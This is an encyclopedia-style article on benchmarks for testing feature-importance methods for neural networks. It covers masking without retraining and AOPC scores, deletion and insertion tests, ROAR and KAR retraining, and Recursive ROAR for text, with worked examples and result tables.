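# Testing feature importance methods by masking, retraining and area scores

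## Masking features without retraining, 2015 to 2018

Feature importance methods estimate which parts of an input a machine learning model relied on when it made a prediction. A feature is one unit of the input, such as a pixel in an image, a word token in a text or a column in a table. People use these methods mostly on neural networks, whose weights are too many and too entangled for anyone to tell from them why the network produced a particular output. A heatmap or a list of highlighted words can look convincing and still be wrong, so researchers have built benchmarks to test the methods. One family of benchmarks masks the features that a method ranks highest and measures how far the model's performance falls. Between 2015 and 2018, these benchmarks usually changed only the inputs and did not retrain the model. Later versions retrain the model on masked data, and some summarize the result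 as the area between two curves.

### What an importance measure produces

An importance measure, or attribution method, takes a trained model and one input and gives every feature a score or a rank. For example, if a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, a measure might explain the label "positive" for the sentence "The plot drags but the acting is superb" by giving "superb" a score of 0.7, "drags" a score of −0.3 and the other words scores close to zero. A positive score marks evidence for the label and a negative score marks evidence against it, though many measures drop the sign. For an image, the scores form a heatmap the same size as the image. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) shows a heatmap for a handwritten 3, with high scores on the horizontal bar and on the empty space at the left, where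 an 8 would have a stroke.

Half a dozen measures recur in the benchmarks. The gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, so a feature scores high if a tiny change in it moves the output a lot. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used it to draw saliency maps for image classifiers. Input times gradient multiplies the derivative by the feature's value, which gives the feature's exact contribution in a purely linear model. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from an uninformative reference input to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) used a black image as the reference and 25 points along the path.

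Guided Backprop also computes a gradient, but it sets negative signals to zero as they pass backwards through a rectified linear unit, a common network component that outputs zero for any negative input. SmoothGrad averages the scores from several copies of the input, each with different random noise added. Attention weights exist only in networks with an attention mechanism, such as the transformers behind modern language models. They set how much each token contributes to the internal representation of another, and some researchers interpret them directly as importance scores.

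### Faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

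Faithfulness is hard to check because there is normally no correct explanation to compare with. Hooker and colleagues observe that anyone who already knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it. Human annotation is no substitute, since it records what people would look at. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier used the road, a heatmap that highlights the road is right, but it scores badly against an annotator's box around the car. The correct explanation is known only in artificial cases, such as a small linear model whose weights anyone can read.

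Masking tests check feature importance indirectly, because there is no known correct answer to compare against. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) credits Samek and colleagues with the principle that masking truly important features should hurt performance more than masking random features. The comparison with random masking is needed because a model usually gets worse once enough of its input is masked, whichever features are masked first. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the approach assumes features contribute independently. When two words carry the same information, masking one of them may change nothing, however much the model uses the pair.

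### The masking test, step by step

The test grew out of an experiment on handwritten digits in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015). Their importance measure, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time and keeps the total constant, so the pixel scores add up to the output. To check the scores, they took 1,011 threes and 983 fours, with pixel values from −1 (white) to 1 (black), and flipped pixels by multiplying their values by −1. The prediction for the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, and very slowly when they started with pixels whose scores were close to zero. Flipping high-scoring pixels in the blank area around a three turned it into an eight, which supports the high scores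 LRP had given to empty space.

Samek and colleagues, many of whom also wrote the LRP paper, extended the idea to colour photographs, where flipping a pixel's sign makes no sense. The general form of the test is as follows.

1. Compute an importance score for every feature of an input and sort the features by score.
2. Replace the top few per cent with an uninformative value, such as black, an average colour, random noise or a mask token. The share of features replaced so far is the masking ratio.
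3. Run the unchanged model on the masked input and record its performance, which may be its accuracy over a dataset or its score for the class it originally predicted.
4. Mask the next few per cent and record again, up to some chosen ratio or until nothing remains.
5. Plot performance against the masking ratio. This is the performance curve. Repeat everything with a random order to get the random baseline.

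Samek and colleagues masked the first 100 squares of each image, or 15.7% of the picture, by filling each 9 by 9 pixel square with uniformly random colours. They repeated the process ten times to even out the noise, and used 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections. LRP produced the largest falls on all three. Deconvolution, which projects a network's activations back into pixel space, came second. The gradient did worst, and on the SUN397 collection it produced a smaller fall than the random baseline. The test doesn't use LRP's rule for distributing scores, so its design did not guarantee that LRP would do best, although the same group developed both the method and the test.

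Masking features from the top of the ranking down is called most relevant first. Masking from the bottom up is called least relevant first, and a good ranking should then leave performance nearly intact until late in the process. The two orders test different parts of the ranking, since a measure can rank the few decisive pixels correctly and still sort the rest badly. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) plots both orders beside the random one, averaged over 5,000 small images. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) plots the same three curves for tokens instead of pixels and divides each value by the performance on the unmasked text.

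### From a curve to a number

Samek and colleagues summarise the most-relevant-first curve by the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Write $f(x^{(0)})$ for the model's output on the intact input, and $f(x^{(k)})$ for its output after $k$ removals. With $L$ removals in all,

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over all images. AOPC is thus the average fall in output across the steps, and a higher value means that the ranking put influential features early.

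In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) argue against comparing AOPC between models, using a model with four features as an example. Its output is $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$, every feature equals 1, and masking sets a feature to 0. The model is linear, so its weights are the correct importance scores.

| Features masked | Most relevant first: feature removed | Output | Least relevant first: feature removed | Output |
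|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.0 | none | 1.0 |
| 1 | $x_4$ | 0.6 | $x_3$ | 0.9 |
| 2 | $x_2$ | 0.3 | $x_1$ | 0.7 |
| 3 | $x_1$ | 0.1 | $x_2$ | 0.4 |
| 4 | $x_3$ | 0.0 | $x_4$ | 0.0 |

Masking from the top gives falls of 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which sum to 3.0. Dividing by five gives an AOPC of 0.60. Masking from the bottom gives a sum of 2.0 and a score of 0.40. A random order scores 0.50 on average. Edin and colleagues leave out step zero and divide by four, so they report 0.75 and 0.50 for the same two orders. Both conventions are in use, and the difference matters on short inputs. Even a perfect ranking scores well below 1 here, because the model relies on all four features.

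Petsiuk and colleagues measure the area under the curve instead. Their deletion test sets pixels to zero in batches, from the most important down, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed. A smaller area is better. Their insertion test starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. In the four-feature model, with zero as the starting value for insertion and straight lines between the points, the correct ranking has a deletion area of 0.375 and an insertion area of 0.625.

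Deletion is the same test as most-relevant-first removal, and insertion is closely related to least-relevant-first removal. If the fill value is the same, restoring the most relevant features first produces the same masked inputs as removing the least relevant features first, in reverse order. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) relies on this correspondence and reports only the two removal orders. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) note in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that the tests differ in practice. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced every pixel and looked at curves for single images, whereas Samek and colleagues stopped at about a sixth of the pixels and averaged over many images.

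Petsiuk and colleagues proposed RISE, an importance measure that covers an image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability the model gives the masked image. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the standard network ResNet-50, RISE reached a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727. Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients and activations of a late network layer, got 0.123 and 0.677. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, got 0.122 and 0.694. RISE's lead on deletion is narrow. The deletion test also suits RISE, which estimates importance by dimming pixels towards zero, the same fill that the test uses.

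The kind of heatmap that scores best on deletion also does not always score best on insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that spread-out heatmaps do better on insertion because they bring in more of the secondary evidence. It gives this as the reason RISE excels at insertion while the paper's own method leads on deletion. It treats deletion as the better test because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it.

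### The distribution-shift objection

All these scores depend on how a model responds to inputs unlike those in its training data, such as a photograph with a hundred squares of coloured noise in it. This mismatch, called distribution shift, can make a model fail even when the information it needs is still there. It was Hooker and colleagues' main objection to masking without retraining. When performance falls, the mask may have removed features the model needed, or it may only have produced an image the model handles badly, and the curve looks the same either way. They found that masking a random 90% of pixels in ImageNet images cut accuracy to 0.5%, although a model retrained on such images reached 63.53%.

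Samek and colleagues had already considered the problem of unfamiliar images. They blamed it for the gradient's poor result on SUN397, since the classifier had been trained on a different dataset. They also wrote that an ideal mask would remove information while keeping the image close to natural ones, and they compared four fills with that in mind. Blurring hardly lowered the output, a constant average colour lowered it gradually, and two kinds of random noise lowered it much faster. Petsiuk and colleagues also rejected blur for deletion, arguing that a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Both teams therefore chose a fill that changed the output more. That is sensible if the fill works by removing information, but noise may also lower the output more because it is less like the images the model was trained on.

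Samek and colleagues had a partial safeguard, the average gap between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves (0.20 in the four-feature example). A fill that lowered the model's score regardless of which pixels it replaced should lower both curves together and leave little gap. Noise made both curves steeper but also widened the gap, which is some evidence that the ranking mattered. The safeguard works fully only if both masks make the image equally unfamiliar to the model, which may not be the case. Top-ranked pixels may sit together on one object while low-ranked ones are scattered over the background, and the shape of a mask can affect the prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval patch of real pixels on a plain canvas may lead a classifier to predict "balloon". A random baseline has the same weakness because its mask is scattered.

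Masking is no more reliable for text. Madsen and colleagues point out that some language models are trained with a mask token, but usually with only 12% or 15% of the tokens hidden, while a masking test hides anywhere from 0% to 100%. They add that a model is likely to lose even this limited ability to handle masked tokens when it is fine-tuned for a particular task. Hooker and colleagues conclude more generally that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned during training to treat it that way.

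## Removing pixels and retraining, 2018 to 2019

One way to make a replacement value uninformative is to train a model on images that contain it. *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates* introduced a benchmark based on this idea, called ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain. Sara Hooker, Dumitru Erhan, Pieter-Jan Kindermans and Been Kim, all at Google Brain, presented a first version at a workshop in 2018 and the full paper at NeurIPS in 2019. ROAR masks the top-ranked pixels in both the training and test images, then trains a new model on the masked training images. If the new model does badly, the strange look of masked images can't be the reason, because the model was trained only on images masked in this way.

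### The procedure

ROAR needs a dataset, a model architecture and an importance measure.

1. Train a model on the original images.
2. Use the importance measure to score every pixel of every training and test image. The scores explain the model's output for the class it predicts, before the softmax (the step that turns a classifier's raw outputs into probabilities).
3. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels with the channel mean, which is the average red, green and blue value.
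4. Train a new model with the same architecture on the masked training images, starting from random weights.
5. Measure its accuracy on the masked test images.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there are five models, and average their accuracies.

Hooker and colleagues removed pixels and retrained at masking ratios of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. At any given ratio, a better ranking leaves lower accuracy. For comparison, they included the random baseline and a ranking from a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that gives high scores to edges. Neither uses the model, so a measure with access to the model's weights should beat both.

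The new model starts from random weights so that it can learn to ignore the fill. Hooker and colleagues note that this works only if the fill is statistically independent of the label.

### A dataset with known answers

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data, where they knew which features carried information about the label. Each example has 16 features, which make up the vector $x$, and a label $y$:

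$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $z$, $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are drawn from a standard normal distribution for each example, while $a$ and $d$ are fixed vectors of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so four features include a small contribution from $z$, which determines the label, and the other 12 contain only noise. A linear model fitted by least squares can solve the task.

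The experiment compared three rankings of 16 features. The correct ranking put the four informative features first, the second was random, and the third reversed the correct order, making it the worst possible. Without retraining, the worst ranking looked good because accuracy fell quickly, even though the first 12 features removed carried no information about the label. With retraining, accuracy under this ranking stayed level until all 12 uninformative features (75% of the total) were gone, then fell as the informative ones were removed. Masking put the three rankings in the right order only when the model was retrained, as in ROAR.

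Hooker and colleagues had distribution shift in mind as the explanation, but the formula allows another one. All 16 features share the noise term $\eta$, so a model can use the "uninformative" features to cancel it. In a smaller case with two features, $x_1 = z/10 + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, the second feature alone reveals nothing about the label. Subtracting it from the first leaves $z/10$, so a model with weights of 1 and −1 is always right. If $x_2$ is set to zero, the same model is right only about 53% of the time. The model relies on $x_2$, so a faithful importance measure ought to give $x_2$ a high score.

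The linear model in the 16-feature task can use the 12 uninformative features in the same way. A retrained model can do without them because the four informative features contain signal and noise in different proportions, so it can cancel the noise using those four alone. The "worst" ranking is therefore the worst guide to which features carry information about the label, as the retraining results correctly showed. It may not be the worst guide to what the fitted model used, because part of the fall in accuracy without retraining may have come from removing features that model relied on.

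### Results on photographs

The main experiment used ResNet-50 both for computing the importance scores and for training on the masked images. It covered three photograph datasets: ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images, Birdsnap, with 47,386 of birds, and Food 101, with 75,750 of dishes. Hooker and colleagues count 18 importance measures, including variants. For each measure, they masked each dataset at five ratios, either by removing the top-ranked pixels or by keeping only those. This produced 540 modified datasets, and they trained five models on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

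Retrained models did surprisingly well even when pixels were removed at random. ResNet-50 reached 76.68% accuracy on intact ImageNet images. With a random 90% of the pixels masked, the original model's accuracy fell by 76 points, and retraining recovered 63 of them. Most of the drop therefore came from distribution shift rather than missing information. Even with 99% of the pixels masked, a retrained model reached 45.40%. Hooker and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy, which is plausible because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar.

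The table gives accuracy, in per cent, after masking the top-ranked 90% of pixels and retraining. Lower accuracy indicates a better importance measure.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
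| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on the gradient | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad, on the gradient | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than both random masking and a filter that doesn't use the model. The gap was small at low masking ratios and largest at 90%. Hooker and colleagues write that the three methods did worse than random masking at every ratio, but their figures show a minor exception at 10%, where Guided Backprop beat random masking by 0.4 to 1.6 points on all three datasets.

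Ordinary SmoothGrad was no help. Hooker and colleagues averaged 15 noisy copies for each image, so it cost about 15 times as much as a single gradient, and masking 90% of pixels by its ranking left Birdsnap accuracy at 65.02%, close to the figure for intact images. Two close relatives of it did far better than everything else. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores from the noisy copies before it averages them. VarGrad takes their variance. If a pixel gets the score $g_i$ in the $i$-th of $J$ copies, and $\bar g$ is its average score, then

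$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{i=1}^{J} g_i^2 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{i=1}^{J} (g_i - \bar g)^2 + \bar g^2$$

The left side is the SmoothGrad-Squared score and the first term on the right is the VarGrad score. When the average is close to zero, the two measures rank pixels almost identically, which explains their similar results.

It is harder to explain why they beat the rest. Squaring removes the sign of a score, so a pixel with a large negative score moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of squaring alone by applying it to single estimates, without averaging. All three basic measures improved and became slightly better than random. Guided Backprop gained the most, 8.43 points at a masking ratio of 90%. Removing the sign therefore explains part of the gap, but squaring and averaging together produced a much larger gain. The masks that SmoothGrad-Squared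 produces also tend to cover whole objects, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* later reported that ROAR favours blurred heatmaps.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute the poor results mainly to the sign of the scores. A negative score often means that a feature supports a different class, but the feature can still help to identify the correct one. For example, two bird species might share a wing bar that is more common in the second. In a photograph of the first species, the wing bar may get a negative score and so remain after the highest-scoring features are masked. With the stronger evidence gone, a retrained model can learn to use the wing bar. In their example with Integrated Gradients, masking 90% of the features by absolute score brought accuracy 6% below random masking, whereas masking by signed score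 left it higher.

They also describe a second way for useful features to get negative scores. A feature may raise the raw output for the correct class but raise the outputs for other classes more, so its contribution becomes negative after the softmax. This cannot explain the 2018 results, because Hooker and colleagues computed their scores before the softmax.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) used a related test called DiffROAR, which compares models retrained on an image's top-ranked pixels with models retrained on its bottom-ranked ones. For one standard network, ResNet18, signed gradients did better than unsigned ones over part of the range of masking ratios. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, gradients from simple networks with ordinary training did no better than random rankings, while gradients from networks trained to withstand small,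 deliberate changes to their inputs did considerably better. The gradient's low scores in ROAR may therefore be partly due to the ResNet-50 models it explained, the only architecture Hooker and colleagues tried on the photographs.

Smaller experiments broadly repeated the main result. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, testing eight measures at five masking ratios with three runs each, for a total of 120 training runs. Integrated Gradients again did badly, even though it satisfies several mathematical requirements that its inventors consider desirable, and Grad-CAM was among the best. In the CIFAR-10 test in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing pixels ranked by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop did not lower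 accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Both papers limited the test to small images because it takes so much computation, and the 2019 paper explicitly rules out ImageNet for that reason.

### Keeping the top-ranked pixels

Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keep and retrain (KAR), which leaves the top-ranked pixels in place, replaces all the others with the channel mean and trains a new model. In this test, a good ranking should keep accuracy as high as possible.

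The paper found that KAR separated the importance measures poorly. On Birdsnap, accuracy ranged from 47.76% to 65.36% across the measures when 10% of the pixels were kept, and from 5.20% to 65.02% when the top-ranked 90% were removed. The paper concludes that it is harder for a ranking to destroy performance by removing pixels than to preserve it by keeping them. Keeping is easy because a random 10% of the pixels already gives 63.60% accuracy on ImageNet, so even a perfect ranking can gain only about 13 points before it reaches the accuracy on intact images.

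The KAR figures are still useful when compared with those for ROAR. KAR at 10% and ROAR at 90% both leave the model with a tenth of each image, but KAR keeps the highest-ranked pixels and ROAR keeps the lowest-ranked. The table compares the two on Birdsnap, again in per cent.

| Ranking | Top 10% of pixels left | Bottom 10% of pixels left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 |
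| Integrated Gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backprop | 62.59 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad, on the gradient | 64.64 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on the gradient | 55.32 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, on the gradient | 55.03 | 9.23 |

If Integrated Gradients ranked pixels no better than chance, each end of its ranking should give about 38% accuracy, but both give at least 60%. This fits the argument about signs: the bottom of a signed ranking holds the most negative pixels, which may be nearly as informative as the most positive ones, and the unimportant pixels lie in the middle. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have no negative scores, so their unimportant pixels end up at the bottom. The choice of masked pixels may also reveal the label, which would raise accuracy at both ends and is another possible reason for results below random. Either way, a ranking can do worse than random when pixels are removed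 in its order even if its scores contain information.

The best measure also differs between the two tests. In KAR, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients keep more accuracy on Birdsnap than SmoothGrad-Squared does, but in ROAR they do far worse than it. A ranking does well in KAR if it finds enough pixels to identify the bird, but to do well in ROAR it has to find nearly all the pixels that could identify the bird, because a new model can use any that remain.

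Cai and colleagues prefer the keeping test (KAR). They argue that a trained model need not have used every informative feature in the data, so an explanation of that model shouldn't be expected to list them all. Their point is sound, but because so many small sets of pixels are sufficient, a ranking can do well on KAR even if the original model hardly used the pixels it ranks highest.

### Judging one model by another

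ROAR tests an importance measure, which explains one trained model, by measuring the accuracy of other models. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained models differ from the original, although they share its architecture, and defend the inference by going through the possible outcomes.

If accuracy falls, they argue, the removed features were very probably also informative to the original model. If accuracy does not fall, there are two explanations. The removed features may have been of no use to the model, perhaps because its architecture can't represent how they relate to the label, as when a linear model is trained on data with a nonlinear pattern. In that case the measure ranked them wrongly, and ROAR correctly gives it a low score. Otherwise the information may be redundant, so that a new model finds it in the features that remain. Accuracy may then stay level until every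 copy is removed, which is one reason they tested several masking ratios.

A fall in accuracy is good evidence that the removed pixels carried information about the label, but weaker evidence that the original model used them. If a program outlined the main object in every photograph without using the classifier, masking those objects would probably lower the accuracy of any retrained model. The program would then do well in ROAR, even if the original classifier had recognised birds by the branches behind them. Comparison with the Sobel filter only partly guards against this, because the filter is just one simple ranking made without the classifier, and a better one could score much higher. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same distinction, saying that masking without retraining measures a particular model, while ROAR is more a measure of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

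Papers sometimes treat ROAR results as evidence of which features the original model relies on. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a new importance measure and tests it with ROAR on CIFAR-10. Masking half the pixels by its ranking lowered accuracy to about 30%, further than any rival measure did. The paper concludes that its measure best identifies the features essential to the model's decisions, but the experiment supports only the claim that these pixels were hard for a new model to replace.

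The case where accuracy holds up is more problematic. A reviewer of the conference paper by Hooker and colleagues raised it with an example from decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with extra marks in the corners that reveal the class. In the reviewer's example, a model has learned to use only the corners.

- A faithful measure ranks the corner pixels first. After they have gone, a new model learns to read the digit itself and accuracy hardly changes, so the measure looks poor.
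- An unfaithful measure ranks both the corners and the digit highly. Masking both leaves a new model with nothing to go on. Accuracy collapses and the measure looks excellent.

ROAR would score the wrong explanation higher here, and testing at more masking ratios doesn't solve the problem. Once the corners are removed, the faithful measure gives no basis for ranking the digit's pixels above the blank ones, since the original model used neither. This is a serious gap because people often use explanations to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't.

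The example depends on a model that ignores much of the useful information in its inputs, and Cai and colleagues point out that nothing in the theory of machine learning rules out such models. A model may be too poorly trained to use a relevant feature, or it may ignore one because another feature supplies the same information. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) adds that a retrained model may keep its accuracy by relying on weak statistical patterns in the remaining features, even if the masked features were important to the original model.

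How often this matters for ordinary image classifiers is an open question that the original experiments don't settle. Another reviewer suggested training two identical networks from different random starting points and comparing their importance rankings. A retrained model would be a fair stand-in for the original only if two such networks relied on much the same pixels. Hooker and colleagues trained five models on every masked dataset, which shows how much the final accuracy varies, but they computed the importance scores for each dataset from a single stored model.

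Even where the stand-in is fair, the result describes the explanations only on average, because the new model learns from a whole dataset of masked images and its accuracy reflects the quality of all the explanations together. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that ROAR does not directly assess the explanation of any one image. Someone deciding whether to trust the heatmap for a particular scan would have to assume that the method that produced it works as well on that scan as it does on average.

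Masking without retraining is still not the better test, because distribution shift could account for most of the effect that such tests measured on ImageNet. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still calls ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for that shift, but notes that the computation needed for retraining has confined it to small experiments. ROAR also introduces a different uncertainty, because redundant features can keep accuracy up after important ones are removed.

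Hooker and colleagues recognised the redundancy problem for some kinds of model. Their example is a decision stump, which predicts from a single feature. Suppose there are four features, A, B, C and D, and that A and D carry the same information about the label. The stump uses A, so a perfect measure gives A the top score and the other three zero. The order A, B, C, D is therefore as correct as any other that starts with A. When features are removed in that order, the retrained stump switches to D after A is removed, and accuracy stays up until D is removed fourth. A random order removes both A and D after 3.3 removals on average, so it can look better than a correct ranking.

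They considered deep networks safe from this problem because every feature can contribute to a network's prediction. They also write that their experiments showed no need to recompute importance after each round of retraining, but they had not tried it because the experiments were too large. A network that can use every feature may still depend heavily on one copy of some information and barely on another, and their random baseline suggests that photographs contain a lot of duplicated information. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) later made this recomputation a standard part of the test.

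## Recomputing importance after each round of masking, 2021 to 2022

Redundant words can mislead ROAR. Suppose a film review contains both "great" and "liked", a classifier calls it positive because of "great", and an importance measure correctly ranks that word first. ROAR masks "great" and trains a new model, which learns to use "liked" and still gets the label right. Accuracy therefore stays as high as if the measure had picked an irrelevant word such as "the". *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, by Andreas Madsen, Nicholas Meade, Vaibhav Adlakha and Siva Reddy, gives this example. The paper, which first appeared in 2021 and was finalized in 2022, adapts ROAR to text and proposes Recursive ROAR, which recomputes importance after every retraining.

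*Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features* (2025) points out that removing the top feature may even improve performance, because correlated features sometimes work better without it.

Redundancy is a problem for only one of the two possible ROAR results. A curve below the random baseline is still a good sign for the importance measure. In his thesis, *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*, Madsen (2024) calls ROAR inconclusive when the curve stays at or above the baseline. Recursive ROAR is meant to make that result informative too.

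### The recursive procedure

1. Train a model on the intact texts and measure its performance.
2. Use the importance measure to rank the tokens of every text, as this model sees them.
3. Replace the top 10% of each text's tokens with a mask token, in the training data and the test data alike.
4. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance on the masked test set.
5. Compute importance again, this time for the new model and the masked texts.
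6. Keep the earlier masks and add the next 10%, choosing the highest-ranked tokens that are still visible.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the masks cover the whole text.

The difference from ROAR is easier to see in symbols. Let $f_t$ be the model trained after $t$ rounds, $M_t$ the set of masked tokens in a text $x$, and $x_{M_t}$ the text with those tokens masked. Let $E(f, x)$ be the ranking that the importance measure produces for model $f$ on text $x$. Then

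$$\text{ROAR:}\quad M_t = \text{top } 10t\% \text{ of } E(f_0, x)$$

$$\text{Recursive ROAR:}\quad M_t = M_{t-1} \cup \text{next } 10\% \text{ by } E(f_{t-1}, x_{M_{t-1}})$$

The documentation for the official code, which Ecosyste.ms lists as *Measuring if attention is explanation with ROAR*, describes the same change. Classic ROAR always ranks tokens with the model trained on unmasked text, while the recursive option uses the model trained at the previous masking step. These are the same model in the first round, so both procedures choose the same tokens, and their masks can differ only from 20% masking onwards.

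In the film review, the retrained model relies on "liked" once "great" is masked. A faithful measure then ranks "liked" first, the next round masks it, and performance falls. Recursion also solves the problem in the decision-stump example from Hooker and colleagues, in which features A and D are duplicates. Recursive ROAR removes both in two steps, because the stump retrained without A uses D, and a correct explanation of that stump ranks D first.

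Recursion helps less at the start of the curve. In the decoy MNIST example, it lets a faithful measure identify the digit once the corner marks are masked, so accuracy eventually falls. But an unfaithful measure that ranked both the marks and the digit highly from the start could make accuracy fall sooner, and so get the better curve.

The procedure also works only if the measure gives a high score to at least one copy of the duplicated information. Leave-one-out, for instance, scores a token by how much the model's output changes when only that token is masked. If the model can make the same prediction from either "great" or "liked", masking one of them changes the output little, so both get low scores. Other words may then rank higher, and recomputing the scores won't help until one of the two happens to be masked.

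### Which model the later rankings explain

Only the first ranking explains the original model. The second explains a model trained on texts with 10% of their tokens masked, and the ninth explains a model trained on texts with 80% masked. A Recursive ROAR curve therefore tests an importance measure on nine models, each trained on less text than the one before. A measure might explain the original model well and the later ones badly, or the reverse. Because the procedure keeps every earlier mask, a poor choice in one round affects all the later ones.

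*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* acknowledges that its results apply to a model architecture rather than to one trained instance of it. A good curve for the gradient, for example, suggests that the gradient tends to explain models of this kind on this task, but it may not explain a particular classifier already in use.

Ordinary ROAR also judges one model by the accuracy of others, but all its explanations come from the original model. Recursive ROAR uses the later models to produce explanations as well as to measure accuracy. The benefit is that it is harder to attribute a flat curve to redundancy. If the later models still predict well, they must be using information that remains unmasked, and a faithful measure ought to find it.

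Neither version fully separates the information a model used from the information in the data. The official code can also rank tokens by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Such a ranking could do well even though it needs no trained model.

### Masking tokens instead of deleting them

Deleting words can change the meaning of the words that remain. Deleting "start but hated the" from "I liked the start but hated the rest" leaves "I liked the rest", which reverses the opinion of the ending. A mask token marks where a word was removed and keeps the other words in their original positions, which matters because language models use word order. As with masked pixels, the new model learns how to treat the mask token during retraining.

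Masking leaves some information behind. Even at a masking ratio of 100%, the length of each text remains, and it may help a model predict the label. The positions of the masks can also help predict the label, which is one reason some curves rise as more tokens are masked. At 100%, the choice of importance measure makes no difference because every token is masked whatever the ranking.

### A test where the correct order is known

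The paper first checked the procedure on the artificial 16-feature dataset that Hooker and colleagues had used, in which four features carry information about the label. The model was linear, and its weights served as the explanation. Recursive ROAR produced the same curve as the ideal removal order, which removes the four informative features first. Ordinary ROAR did not, even with the same kind of explanation.

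The formula for the data suggests why. Each feature contains the signal $z$ in proportion to $a_i$, the noise $\eta$ in proportion to $d_i$, and some of the noise $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is a single number shared by all the features, as the formula reads, a linear model can recover $z$ exactly by choosing weights $w_i$ that satisfy

$$\sum_i w_i d_i = 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i a_i \neq 0$$

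The first two conditions cancel the noise and the third keeps the signal. Three features are normally enough to meet all three conditions if at least one of them is informative. The four informative features are therefore highly redundant. After three of them are removed, a new model can still predict the label by combining the fourth with two features that contain only noise.

This makes a fixed ranking risky. Suppose the fourth informative feature has a small $a_i$. The original model may give it a smaller weight than some of the features it uses to cancel noise, in which case ordinary ROAR removes it late and accuracy stays high until then. Once the other three informative features are gone, a retrained model can get its signal only from this one, but it can divide the noise cancelling among 12 others. It will therefore usually give the informative feature the largest weight, and Recursive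 ROAR will remove that feature next.

The worst possible order removes the 12 uninformative features first. Madsen notes that performance has still not fallen after 13 removals, because redundancies remain. By the same algebra, the three informative features left at that point are just enough to cancel both kinds of noise.

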